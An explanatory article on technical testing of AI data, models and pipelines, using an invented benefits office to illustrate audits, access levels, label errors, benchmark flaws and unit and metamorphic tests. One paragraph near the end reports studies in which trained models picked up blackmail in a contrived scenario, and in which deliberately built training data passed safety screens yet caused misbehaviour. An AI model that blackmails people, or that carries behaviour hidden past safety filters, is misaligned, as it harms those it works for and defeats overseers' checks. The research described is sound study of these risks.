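# Technical Testing of AI Datasets and Models in Risk Management

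## What is tested, and how testing fits into risk management

Technical testing is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) risk management in which people run set procedures on an AI system, or on the data and code behind it, and record the results. The results are usually numbers, such as the share of cases a model gets right or the number of duplicate records in a dataset. Organisations test alongside governance, which means writing policies, assigning responsibilities, keeping documents and holding reviews. Governance alone can miss faults that only measurement exposes, though how far testing makes up for this is debatable.

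Most AI systems now in use are built with machine learning. A training program derives a model from examples, so developers don't have to write a rule for every decision. But they may be unable to predict how the model will treat a particular case, so they have to test it.

For example, a hypothetical benefits office receives more applications than its staff can check by hand, so it trains a model on past applications. The model flags new applications that probably contain an error, such as a misstated income, and an officer checks those manually.

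### Data, model and code

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024), a survey by researchers from universities, public bodies and companies, divides what can be examined in an AI system into data, model and development. Data covers the system's inputs and outputs, plus any simulated environment in which developers try it. The model consists of a mathematical form, parameters (numbers set during training), hyperparameters (settings that developers choose beforehand) and an objective function (the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower). Development covers the design, documentation, infrastructure, code and open-source libraries.

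The data, the model and the code can each have a technical defect, a fault that makes the system behave differently from how its makers intended or claimed. In the benefits office, the data would be defective if officers had checked applications from one district thoroughly and approved the rest without checking them, since the records would show errors only in that district. The model would be defective if it had learned a pattern that held for last year's applications but fails on this year's. The code would be defective if it multiplied every income by twelve, including those that applicants had already given as yearly figures. All three defects would produce poor flags, and the officers could not tell from the flags alone whether the data, the model or the code was at fault.

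Koshiyama and colleagues note that quality concerns about the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, which applied rules written by people, focused mainly on the model and its development. Machine learning added data as a source of risk, and the data interacts with the model in complicated ways.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) that many AI systems are hard to test by the usual engineering method, which is to test each unit and then how the units fit together. Large models behave unpredictably, and a component that works well in one setting may do worse when people interact with it differently. The office's officers are part of the system in this sense, so a model with respectable test results can still do harm if they accept every flag without checking it.

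### The cycle of identifying, measuring, treating and monitoring

Risk management is a cycle in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, measures how likely or how bad it is, treats the risk, and monitors what happens afterwards. NIST's voluntary framework for AI risk follows much the same sequence. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), which NIST is revising, has four functions: map, measure, manage and govern. Mapping establishes the setting and the risks in it. Most technical tests belong to measuring. Managing means deciding what to do about the results, including whether to go ahead with the system. Governing applies across the other three functions, and monitoring is part of both measuring and managing.

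At the benefits office, the cycle might begin when staff identify a risk that the model flags people with irregular incomes too readily. Testers then compare how often it wrongly flags these people with how often it wrongly flags everyone else. If the gap is large, managers can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk, which are the four options that NIST lists. They might retrain the model on better data, or stop using it for this group. The testers then measure again, because a repair may introduce a new fault.

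Repeated testing matters even when nobody has repaired anything. NIST recommends testing before deployment and regularly during operation. Some organisations retrain their models weekly or even daily on fresh data, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together, notes in *Auditing algorithms* (2022) that earlier performance figures may no longer hold after retraining. NIST also wants organisations to record the risks that they will not or cannot measure. This is useful because a report full of numbers can otherwise give the impression that it covers everything.

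Financial supervisors use the same vocabulary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners that uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. OCC (2026) tells examiners to treat AI as adding to risks that banks already carry, such as credit and compliance risk, rather than as a separate risk category. Banks should identify, measure, monitor and control AI's contribution along with the rest of those risks. The framework's sixteen components include one for governance and accountability, under the heading of oversight, and one for testing, under the heading of assurance, meaning evidence that controls keep working.

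How much testing a system needs depends mainly on what happens if it fails. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program with authority to start payments could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Considering cost, the DRCF similarly argues that a deep technical audit may suit medical screening, where people's health is at stake, but is unnecessary in most contexts.

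### Technical tests and governance processes

A technical test is a procedure applied to data, code or a model that yields an observable result, usually a number. A governance process is any policy, role, document, review or sign-off that an organisation uses to direct and check its AI work. For example, the benefits office runs a test when it compares how often its model flags younger and older applicants. A manager's signature confirming that the comparison took place is part of governance, and it is only as useful as the comparison itself.

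NIST's 2025 outline defines evaluation as any determination, quantitative or not, of how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a method of evaluation that uses a specified, repeatable procedure to measure a defined characteristic. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verifying the benefits model means checking that it meets the specification the office gave its supplier, while validating it means checking that it serves the office's actual need. A model can pass verification and still fail validation if the specification was poor. The abbreviation TEVV covers all four terms. Practice is still unsettled. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which NIST released as a draft in August, offers a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments, and NIST was still inviting comments on how to define the basic terms.

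An audit is a structured assessment of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. DRCF distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of audit | What the auditor examines | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether the organisation has the right policies and has followed them | Impact assessment, compliance review |
| Empirical | What the system does, judged from its inputs and outputs | Test queries, simulated users, collection of published outputs |
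| Technical | The data, source code and methods inside the system | Code review, performance testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) |

DRCF illustrates all three types of audit with a platform that uses an algorithm to detect hate speech. Governance auditors would read the platform's moderation policy, compare its definition of hate speech with the legal one, and check whether people review the uncertain cases. Empirical auditors would create simulated users, post content that is plainly harmful, plainly harmless or ambiguous, and see what the system removes. Technical auditors would examine the training data, the objective the developers optimised the model for, and the performance figures.

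The best-known empirical audit concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's predictions with what those defendants did over the following two years, and reported racial bias. Empirical audits like this one are attractive because they can be done from the outside. However, DRCF observes that such an audit can establish that the outputs are faulty but does not generally explain why or how to fix them. DRCF therefore suggests that regulators may treat it as a first step before a technical audit.

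Both empirical and technical audits include technical tests. Feeding a system prepared inputs and counting its mistakes is a test, whether or not the tester can see inside the system. DRCF also places under technical audit some activities that are closer to a review, such as interviewing developers about how they built the model.

### Qualitative and quantitative assessment

Assessments can also be divided by the form their findings take. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) separates qualitative assessments from quantitative ones. In a quantitative assessment, the assessor computes well-defined metrics, which are fixed calculations that turn test results into numbers. A qualitative assessment produces findings that numbers cannot usefully replace, such as an account of how a team chose its training data.

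The three researchers, all at IBM, had a common situation in mind: an organisation buys a model from a vendor, or acquires one along with another company, and has no record of how it was built. Reconstructing that history may cost too much or be impossible. They compare testing such a model to a home inspection. The inspector did not see the house being built and may know little about its past, but can still measure its present state, write a report and recommend repairs. The comparison makes AI testing sound a little more established than it is, because home inspectors rely on measures that their trade settled long ago and AI testers have fewer of those.

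Quantitative testing makes comparison easier. If two vendors offer models to the benefits office, it can run both on the same applications and compare the results. But a tester who computes a fixed list of metrics finds only the kinds of problems those metrics measure. Someone who talks to the officers might learn that they have begun to ignore flags on Friday afternoons, which no planned metric would have picked up. Piorkowski and colleagues favour combining quantitative and qualitative testing, as a physician does who asks how the patient feels and also orders a blood test, and using the results of each to suggest what to try next with the other.

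Whether an assessment is a technical test depends on what the tester examines. The distinction between testing and governance therefore does not quite match the distinction between quantitative and qualitative work. An expert who finds a mistake by reading source code has examined the system itself, even though the review produces no number. A compliance department can report that 95 per cent of its projects have a signed impact assessment without examining any system.

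### Five areas of risk

Testers need to know what to look for. Koshiyama and colleagues sort the risks into a small number of areas. Their 2024 paper has four, with performance and robustness together in one. In their shorter summary for the OECD's AI policy site, also called *Towards algorithm auditing*, they split that area and arrive at five:

- Efficacy: the system may do its job less well than its intended use requires, especially on cases it has not seen.
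- Robustness: the system may fail when the data changes or when someone attacks it.
- Bias: the system may treat individuals or groups unfairly.
- Explainability: users and developers may be unable to understand the system or its outputs.
- Privacy: the system may leak personal or critical data, or let outsiders reconstruct it.

The split is useful because a model can do well on ordinary applications but fail badly when the office redesigns its form, and a single heading would hide this. Explainability is narrower than transparency, which also includes what people can learn about how an organisation made a system and what the system is for.

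The areas affect one another. Removing a variable to protect applicants' privacy may lower accuracy, and so can correcting for bias. Koshiyama and colleagues write that trustworthy AI hardly ever involves solutions, only trade-offs to manage. After a repair in one area, testers therefore have reason to repeat the tests in the others.

### Seven levels of access

Testers can measure a system more thoroughly when its owner gives them more access to it. Piorkowski and colleagues say testers must at least be able to send inputs to the model and see its outputs, ideally using inputs similar to those it will receive in use.

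Engineers often distinguish black-box access, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs, from white-box access, where the tester can see everything. Koshiyama and colleagues consider this too coarse and define seven levels of access, each including everything the lower levels allow.

| Level | What the tester has | A test or check that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Information about the development process, but no use of the model | Working through a checklist |
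| 2. Model access | Ability to query the model with made-up inputs | Searching for small changes that upset the output |
| 3. Input access | The input data from training and validation | Comparing how often groups receive a given output |
| 4. Outcome access | The correct answers for those inputs | Counting right and wrong outputs |
| 5. Parameter control | Ability to alter the parameters | Checking whether small alterations change the results |
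| 6. Learning goal | The objective and procedure of training | Retraining the model and stress-testing it |
| 7. White-box access | Everything, including the type and architecture of the model | Reviewing why the developers chose this model |

In the benefits office example, a tester at level 1 can read how the office says it built the model but cannot submit applications. At level 2, the tester can submit an invented application, then change only the postcode and resubmit it to see whether a flag appears. If it does, the postcode matters to the model. The tester still does not know how much it matters in practice, because the invented applications may look nothing like real ones.

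Levels 3 and 4 close much of that gap. With the real applications, the tester can work out what share of each age group the model flags. If it flags older applicants more often, the tester at level 3 cannot tell whether they made more errors or were wrongly flagged more often. Level 4 adds the record of which applications contained errors, so the tester can separate correct flags from incorrect ones.

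A tester at level 4 who finds too many undeserved flags can report them and build a rival model for comparison. At level 6, the tester can also retrain the office's own model with a different weight on missed errors, then check whether it produces fewer undeserved flags and whether its performance worsens in other ways.

Owners have reasons to limit access, because each higher level exposes more trade secrets and often more personal data. Koshiyama and colleagues therefore consider level 7 best suited to internal auditors and in-house consultants. They read the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, as requiring only level 1, and New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, as requiring level 4 so that auditors can compare outcomes between groups. The level 4 reading seems slightly inconsistent with their own scheme, in which a simple comparison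 of outcomes is already possible at level 3.

Company teams may have full access to a system, while external researchers often can only query the finished product, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). At the companies that build the most advanced models, outside testers are often limited to black-box queries, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes even this access as dependent on the developer's discretion. But outsiders often see behaviour in real use that never arises in a company's controlled tests.

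Not every case fits the single ordering of the seven levels. Developers of open-weight language models publish the parameters but often withhold the training data, so a tester has part of level 7 but lacks part of level 3. *Frontier AI Auditing* handles this by treating source code, training data and internal test results as a separate kind of access, "outside-the-box", which an owner can grant with or without access to the model's internals. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the same term.

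Writers use "grey-box" to mean quite different things. Koshiyama and colleagues use it for level 4, which gives access to the training data and correct answers but not the parameters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating AI systems after an incident, uses it for access to the logs, prompts and configuration that a company holds when it runs somebody else's model, and explicitly excludes the training data. Readers who see the term in an audit report should therefore check which materials the auditor had.

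### The benefits office in numbers

Suppose the office wants to know how well its model works. It sets aside 2,000 applications that were not used in training, and officers check each one by hand and label whether it contains an error. These applications form a test set, which is a set of labelled cases that developers keep out of training so they can use them to measure a model. The office and all the figures are invented, and the labels are assumed to be correct.

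Of the 2,000 applications, 200 contain an error and 1,800 do not. The model, which has no access to the labels, flags 300. When the testers compare the flags with the labels, they find that 120 of the 300 are right. Everything else follows by subtraction:

- 300 flagged − 120 rightly flagged = 180 wrongly flagged
- 200 with an error − 120 found = 80 missed
- 1,800 without an error − 180 wrongly flagged = 1,620 rightly left alone

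| | Contains an error | Contains no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 1,620 | 1,700 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The four counts in the middle of the table have standard names. "Positive" means only that the model raised a flag, and "true" or "false" shows whether the model was correct.

The 120 true positives are applications that contain an error and that the model flagged. An officer looks at them and can correct the error before the office pays out.

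The 180 false positives are applications that the model flagged although nothing was wrong with them. These applicants wait longer and may have to send more documents, and officers spend time on their applications for no benefit.

The 80 false negatives are applications with an error that the model missed. No officer checks an application without a flag, so the office may pay too little or too much. For the same reason, these cases are the hardest to notice outside a test.

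The 1,620 true negatives contain no error and received no flag. The office saves time by letting them through without a manual check.

With the totals fixed at 200 errors and 300 flags, changing one of the four counts changes the other three. If one more flag had been correct, there would have been 121 true positives, 179 false positives, 79 false negatives and 1,621 true negatives. A tester who had the applications and the model but not the labels would know only the totals in the right-hand column, 300 flagged and 1,700 not flagged.

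## Testing the dataset

The counts for the benefits office depend on the assumption that officers labelled all 2,000 applications correctly. Real labels contain mistakes, as do other parts of most datasets, so testers have reason to examine the data before using it to judge a model.

A dataset can be of poor quality, with missing, repeated or wrong entries. It can also be accurate but unrepresentative, because it leaves out some of the people the system will deal with. Or it can be accurate and representative but record something other than what the organisation needs to know. *Data Auditing* (Pearce, 2019) describes gaps in coverage as errors of representation, and data that does not measure what it should as "errors of measurement". These problems need different repairs. The organisation can correct a wrong income figure, but correcting entries will not add people who never appeared in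 the data, and collecting more records does not help if they record the wrong thing.

### Missing values, impossible values and duplicates

The simplest data tests count missing, impossible or contradictory values. Completeness is the share of records that have a value in a given field, and a low share can reveal faulty forms or lost data. A range check counts impossible values, such as a negative rent or a date of birth in the future, which usually come from typing mistakes or bad conversions. A consistency check compares fields with each other, for example to find applicants who are younger than their children.

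A value can be missing without being blank. If the office's software writes 0 whenever an applicant skips the income question, measured completeness will be 100 per cent, and a range check will not catch the error because some applicants really have no income. A tester would have to notice that zeros are oddly common.

Pearce suggests that organisations first decide which fields are critical, because large ones cannot audit all their data, and then set a threshold for each critical field. The auditor checks whether the choice of fields is reasonable, which fields meet their thresholds, and what the organisation does about those that don't. Plotting the results over time also helps, because a field's completeness can start to fall while it still meets its threshold. But meeting a threshold does not show where the gaps are. If 2 per cent of incomes are missing at random, this may not matter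 to the office, but if the missing incomes all belong to self-employed applicants, the model will learn less about that group.

Testers find exact duplicates by comparing records, and near-duplicates by measuring similarity. Duplicates give a case extra weight, and copies that appear in both the training data and the test set cause data leakage, which inflates measured performance. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found duplicate images in the Caltech-256 image dataset and no earlier mention of them. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has two classes for the same garment, the maillot, so a model can recognise the garment and still be marked wrong.

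### Agreement between labellers

When people label the data, testers can have two or more of them label the same items independently and compute how often their labels agree. Low agreement is a sign of vague instructions, careless work or cases that have no clear answer.

The raw percentage can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two officers check the same 200 applications, each finds 20 errors, and they agree on 180 applications, or 90 per cent. Two people who handed out labels at random at those rates would already agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common metric, corrects for this:

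kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The middling 0.44 is the more informative figure here because the officers found only 10 errors in common, and each found 10 that the other missed.

Experts also disagree about labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had experts review 1,934 ImageNet photographs, with at least two people on each. The experts agreed on 77 per cent and settled the rest by discussion. High agreement does not prove that the labels are correct, since officers who learned the same wrong rule will agree with each other.

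### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Checking every label by hand is impractical for most datasets. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to choose which labels people should check. The method needs only the existing labels and a model that outputs a probability for each class.

1. Predict each item with a model that did not train on it. The tester splits the data into, say, four parts, trains on three, predicts the fourth, and repeats until every item has a prediction.
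2. Set a threshold for each class. This is the average probability that the model assigns to the class among the items that already have that label.
3. Look for items whose probability for some class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. If it differs from the item's label, the label is suspect.
4. Put the counts in a table of given labels against probable true labels, and scale it to match the number of items with each label. The share of items off the diagonal, where the two disagree, is the estimated error rate.
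5. Rank all items by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other. Starting from the lowest, flag as many items as the estimated error rate implies.
6. Have people check the flagged items.

The separate thresholds matter when one class is rare. In the benefits office, the model might assign "error" an average probability of 0.40 among applications with that label, and "no error" an average of 0.90 among the others. Suppose an application is labelled "no error", but the model gives 0.45 to "error" and 0.55 to "no error". A tester who chose the more probable class would keep the label. Confident learning counts it as a probable labelling error, because 0.45 is above the threshold of 0.40 for "error" and 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.90 for "no error".

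In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied the method to ten well-known test sets. Five paid online workers looked at each flagged item, or at a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

| Test set | Contents | Checked flags that people confirmed | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
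| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 20% | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup messages | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 26% | 5.85% |
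| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |

The average error rate was 3.3 per cent, and human reviewers confirmed about half of the flagged items. Without their review, the reported error rate for MNIST would have been nearly seven times as high.

The rates are also lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged items. The experts who reviewed ImageNet also checked unflagged photographs and judged 16 per cent of them mislabelled, compared with 41 per cent of the flagged ones. Since 89 per cent of ImageNet was unflagged, the true error rate is probably close to 20 per cent. Confident learning was useful for deciding which items to check first, but it missed most of the errors.

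The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. This is plausible for photographs, where people confuse a tiger with a cheetah more often than with a CD player. The assumption would fail in the earlier example of defective data, where the benefits office's records showed errors only in the one district that officers had checked thoroughly. A model trained on those records would predict no errors elsewhere, so its predictions would agree with the wrong labels and the method would flag few of them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that, even on photographs, the label errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10 do not match the ones people recognise.

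### How wrong labels distort a measurement

Suppose the officers look again at the benefits office's 180 false positives and find that 60 of them did contain an error. Precision, the share of flags that are right, changes as follows:

- Before relabelling: 120 ÷ 300 = 40%
- After relabelling: (120 + 60) ÷ 300 = 60%

The model and its flags are the same. If managers had rejected the model for its 40 per cent precision, they would have blamed it for the officers' mistakes.

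However, the officers rechecked only cases where the label and the model disagreed, so any correction could only improve the model's score. Some of the 120 true positives and 1,620 true negatives may also have wrong labels. A fairer recheck would include a random sample of these cases and would not show the officers which applications the model had flagged.

Wrong labels can also change which model looks best. Correcting ImageNet's labels left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But when the models were ranked only on the mislabelled photographs, human corrections moved NASNet, a large model, from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller suggest that the larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled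 photographs rose from 2.9 per cent to about 9 per cent. An organisation whose records contain more wrong labels than ImageNet could therefore choose the wrong model.

### Errors in the benchmarks for language models

Most of those ten test sets are now mainly of historical interest. Developers compare language models on newer benchmarks, which are shared test sets with a fixed scoring rule. In 2026, reviewers found far higher error rates in some of these benchmarks, probably partly because few people can check the answers to the hardest questions.

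Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 such questions from many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts review them with help from models. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. After the revision, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or the answer had been wrong. The reviewers used disagreement between models and the answer key as one sign of a bad item, so part of the rise may come from the same one-sided checking as in the benefits office.

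Datasets written by experts can also contain errors. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42 per cent. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

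Coding benchmarks have a different weakness because they use automated tests instead of an answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported material flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed. Because of how these tasks were chosen, the percentage does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark, but at least 82 of them, or 16 per cent, had flaws. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Correct programs failed some tests that required details missing from the instructions, while incomplete programs passed others that checked too little. The best pass rate had by then reached 80.3 per cent, so models were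 passing some of the broken tasks.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys without reading the questions. They used item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. On a sound question, stronger models choose the official answer more often than weaker ones, but this pattern tends to reverse if the official answer is wrong. They collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, and flagged a question when a curve that falls with ability fitted the answers better than one that rises. Of the 874 flagged questions, 81 per cent had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3 per cent of the rest.

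These percentages need some caution, because the verdict on each key came from a language model that combined the judgements of several others. The evidence for the errors is therefore similar in kind to the evidence that produced the flags. A much simpler check did nearly as well. Of the 200 questions that Land and Bikel's method ranked as most suspect, 95 per cent had a wrong key, compared with 91.5 per cent when they ranked questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key.

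Land and Bikel traced many of the errors to older benchmarks, whose questions later developers had copied along with the mistakes. Translation adds more errors. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that less than 10 per cent of a sample from a machine-translated Icelandic version of MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, was valid, although the sample was small and the agreement between raters was doubtful. A sample from a different benchmark, which people had translated and adapted, had no severe flaws. *BenchMarker* (2026), which uses a language model as the judge, reports two or more writing flaws in 64 per cent of the questions in the English MMLU, though a badly written question can still have the right answer.

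### Coverage of the population

Testers check coverage by comparing the make-up of the dataset with that of the population the system will serve. Suppose 20 per cent of the benefits office's applications arrive on paper, but paper forms make up only 4 per cent of the training data because staff never scanned the older ones. Even if every record is correct, the training data contains few examples of the mistakes people make on paper.

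Small gaps can arise by chance. If paper forms made up 18 per cent of the training data, chance could easily explain the difference in a set of 100 records but would almost never produce it in 10,000. A chi-squared test calculates how likely chance is to produce differences at least this large across several groups at once.

A test dataset that matches the population may not include enough cases from small groups. A group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants would supply about 20 of the 2,000 test applications, and only two of those would contain an error if the group made errors at the general rate. Two errors are too few to judge how well the model finds errors in that group. Testers may therefore deliberately collect extra cases from small groups and correct for this when they compute overall results.

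### Proxies for protected characteristics

A protected characteristic is one on which the law restricts discrimination, such as sex, ethnicity or age. Deleting it from a dataset does not remove the information if other fields can stand in for it, as a postcode often can for ethnicity. Testers check for such proxies by training a separate model to predict the characteristic from the remaining fields. If its predictions are clearly more accurate than always guessing the largest group, the dataset contains a proxy, and the testers can remove fields one at a time to find it. For example, if 80 per cent of applicants belong to one group, always guessing that group is right 80 per cent of the time, so a model with 81 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of a proxy.

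One example is CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web, which its makers offered with faces blurred by default. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that models trained on the blurred images could still classify race and gender better than chance. Other details in the pictures may have served as proxies for race and gender. But Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring software missed at least 100 million faces, which may also explain the result, so it does not establish how much the proxies contributed.

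Testers who find a proxy must still decide whether the model should use it. Income, for example, may be related to ethnicity and still help to predict mistakes on a form. To find proxies, testers need to know the protected characteristic for at least some people. Koshiyama and colleagues list population balance among the checks for bias, and data minimisation, which means keeping no more personal data than necessary, among those for privacy. An office that never recorded ethnicity does well on data minimisation but cannot test whether income is a proxy for ethnicity.

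### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Data can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong thing, as with a health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their need for it. The benefits office wants to know which applications contain an error, but its past records show only where an officer found one. If officers checked applicants with irregular incomes more closely, the model will partly learn which applicants officers tend to check.

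Comparing the records with a more direct measurement can reveal this. The officers' thorough check of the test set found errors in 10 per cent of applications. If the office's past records showed errors in only 6 per cent of similar applications, many errors had probably gone unnoticed, and the testers could check whose applications contained them. The overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro are a comparable fault. They measured how closely a program resembled the original programmer's solution, but users of the benchmark wanted to know whether the program worked.

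### Web-scale data and the limits of screening

The benefits office could in principle have someone read every record. But a person looking at one image per second would need about 400 years to get through CommonPool, so testers have to take samples. If a random sample of 300 items contains no example of a fault, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the fault affects fewer than 1 per cent of items in the dataset.

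CommonPool contains 12.8 billion images, so a fault in one per cent of them affects 128 million. Rarer faults can also be serious. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés, or about one in 94,000. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 images would contain none roughly nine times out of ten. Targeted searches work better for rare faults, but they find only what somebody has thought to look for.

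CommonPool is also a list of links, and each user downloads the images separately, so two copies may differ. Problems may also be discovered too late. LAION withdrew a similar collection, LAION-5B, in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version the following August. Companies had already trained well-known image generators on parts of the original, and cleaning the dataset did not change those models.

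Developers of language models also screen training examples one by one and discard those that show unwanted behaviour. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that this often works surprisingly badly. In the study, a new model learned from answers written by an existing "teacher" model and picked up odd behaviours, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different teacher removed these two behaviours, but deleting the prompts and answers did not. Engels and Nanda could not identify what in the remaining data passed the behaviours on. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberately constructed training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a small research model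 misbehave.

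## Testing the code and the data pipeline

Accurate records can still become poor training data if the programs that handle them contain mistakes. At the benefits office, one program collects the applications, another turns the answers into numbers, and others split the records into training and test sets, train the model and score it. Together, these programs form a data pipeline. Part of it keeps running after launch because every new application needs the same conversion before the model can process it.

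### Why the faults are hard to see

Machine-learning code usually keeps running when it has a fault, whereas a fault in ordinary software often stops the program or produces an answer that somebody recognises as wrong. In the earlier example of defective code, the office's program multiplied every income by twelve, including incomes that were already yearly. An applicant with 18,000 a year then appears in the data with 216,000, which is a valid number, so nothing crashes. Training also works, because the model can rely on other fields and partly adapt to the inflated incomes. If the finished model finds 60 per cent of the errors, that looks reasonable for a hard task, and nobody at the office knows how many a fault-free version would have found.

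Testers can calculate the correct output of a payroll program by hand, but they have no rule for calculating the correct output of a model that gives an application a 37 per cent chance of containing an error. They can instead check the parts of the pipeline that do have known answers, or check whether several outputs are consistent with each other.

Faults that raise the score are probably the most likely to go unnoticed, because people tend to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them.

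### Code review and unit tests

In a code review, someone other than the programmer reads the code. A reviewer at the benefits office could notice that the program multiplies income by twelve without checking the field where applicants say whether the figure is monthly or yearly.

Reading code is also a direct way to learn what developers meant a system to do. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) recommends it for finding out what objective a machine-learning system optimises. DRCF mentions a case in which Australia's competition regulator inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago and found that the ranking favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over hotels with the cheapest rates. But large systems are difficult to review. The Institute points out that individual engineers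 at big companies rarely understand how every part of their platform works.

A unit test runs one small piece of code on an input with a known answer. For the income conversion, two tests would be enough to expose the fault:

- A monthly income of 1,500 should become 18,000. The faulty code passes.
- A yearly income of 18,000 should stay 18,000. The faulty code returns 216,000 and fails.

It helps if a second person writes some of the tests, because a programmer who forgot about yearly incomes would probably write only the test for monthly ones. Unit tests can run automatically after every change to the code, whereas a review covers only the version that the reviewer read.

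### Reproducing a result and comparing implementations

A second team can also try to reproduce a result from scratch, using the original records and a written description of the method. Rerunning the old code on the old data is a weaker check, because it confirms that the reported figures came from that code but repeats any mistakes. For this reason, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) calls a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct.

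Suppose the second team's model finds 104 of the 200 errors in the test set, while the office reported 120. Some difference is normal because training involves random choices, so the team trains its model several times with different random starting points. If the results range from 101 to 108, chance probably doesn't explain the gap, and the two teams can compare their data after each step until they find where the versions diverge.

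Testers can also give the same inputs to two programs that should do the same job. The benefits office already has one program that prepared the training records and another that prepares live applications. A tester can send all 2,000 test applications through both and compare the flags one by one. If an application gets a flag by only one route, the tester knows that at least one program is faulty, without having to know whether the application contains an error. Comparing only the totals could hide a fault, since both routes could produce 300 flags but on different applications. The method misses any fault that the two programs share, for instance because both programmers misread the same instruction.

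### Metamorphic testing

In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether that effect occurs. The tester does not need to know the correct output for either input.

At the benefits office, a tester could submit an application with an income of 18,000 a year, then submit it again with 1,500 a month. The incomes are equal, so the model should give both applications the same probability of an error. With the faulty conversion, the model receives 216,000 for the first and 18,000 for the second, and the probabilities will probably differ. The tester should compare probabilities and not just flags, because a change from 20 to 35 per cent may not trigger a flag.

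Other tests check that the output either moves in the expected direction or stays the same. For example, adding a bank statement that contradicts the stated income should not lower the predicted likelihood of an error. A failure here is harder to interpret because the cause may be a coding fault or an odd pattern that the model learned from the records.

Testers can also shuffle the labels of all applications before the pipeline starts, so that "error" and "no error" are unrelated to the contents, and then run everything as usual. The model should now do no better than chance. If it flags 300 of the 2,000 test applications, or 15 per cent, it should find about 30 of the 200 labelled "error". If it repeatedly finds many more, information about the test labels has reached the training process.

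Passing these tests does not make a model good. A model that never flags anyone would pass the income test every time.

### Data leakage

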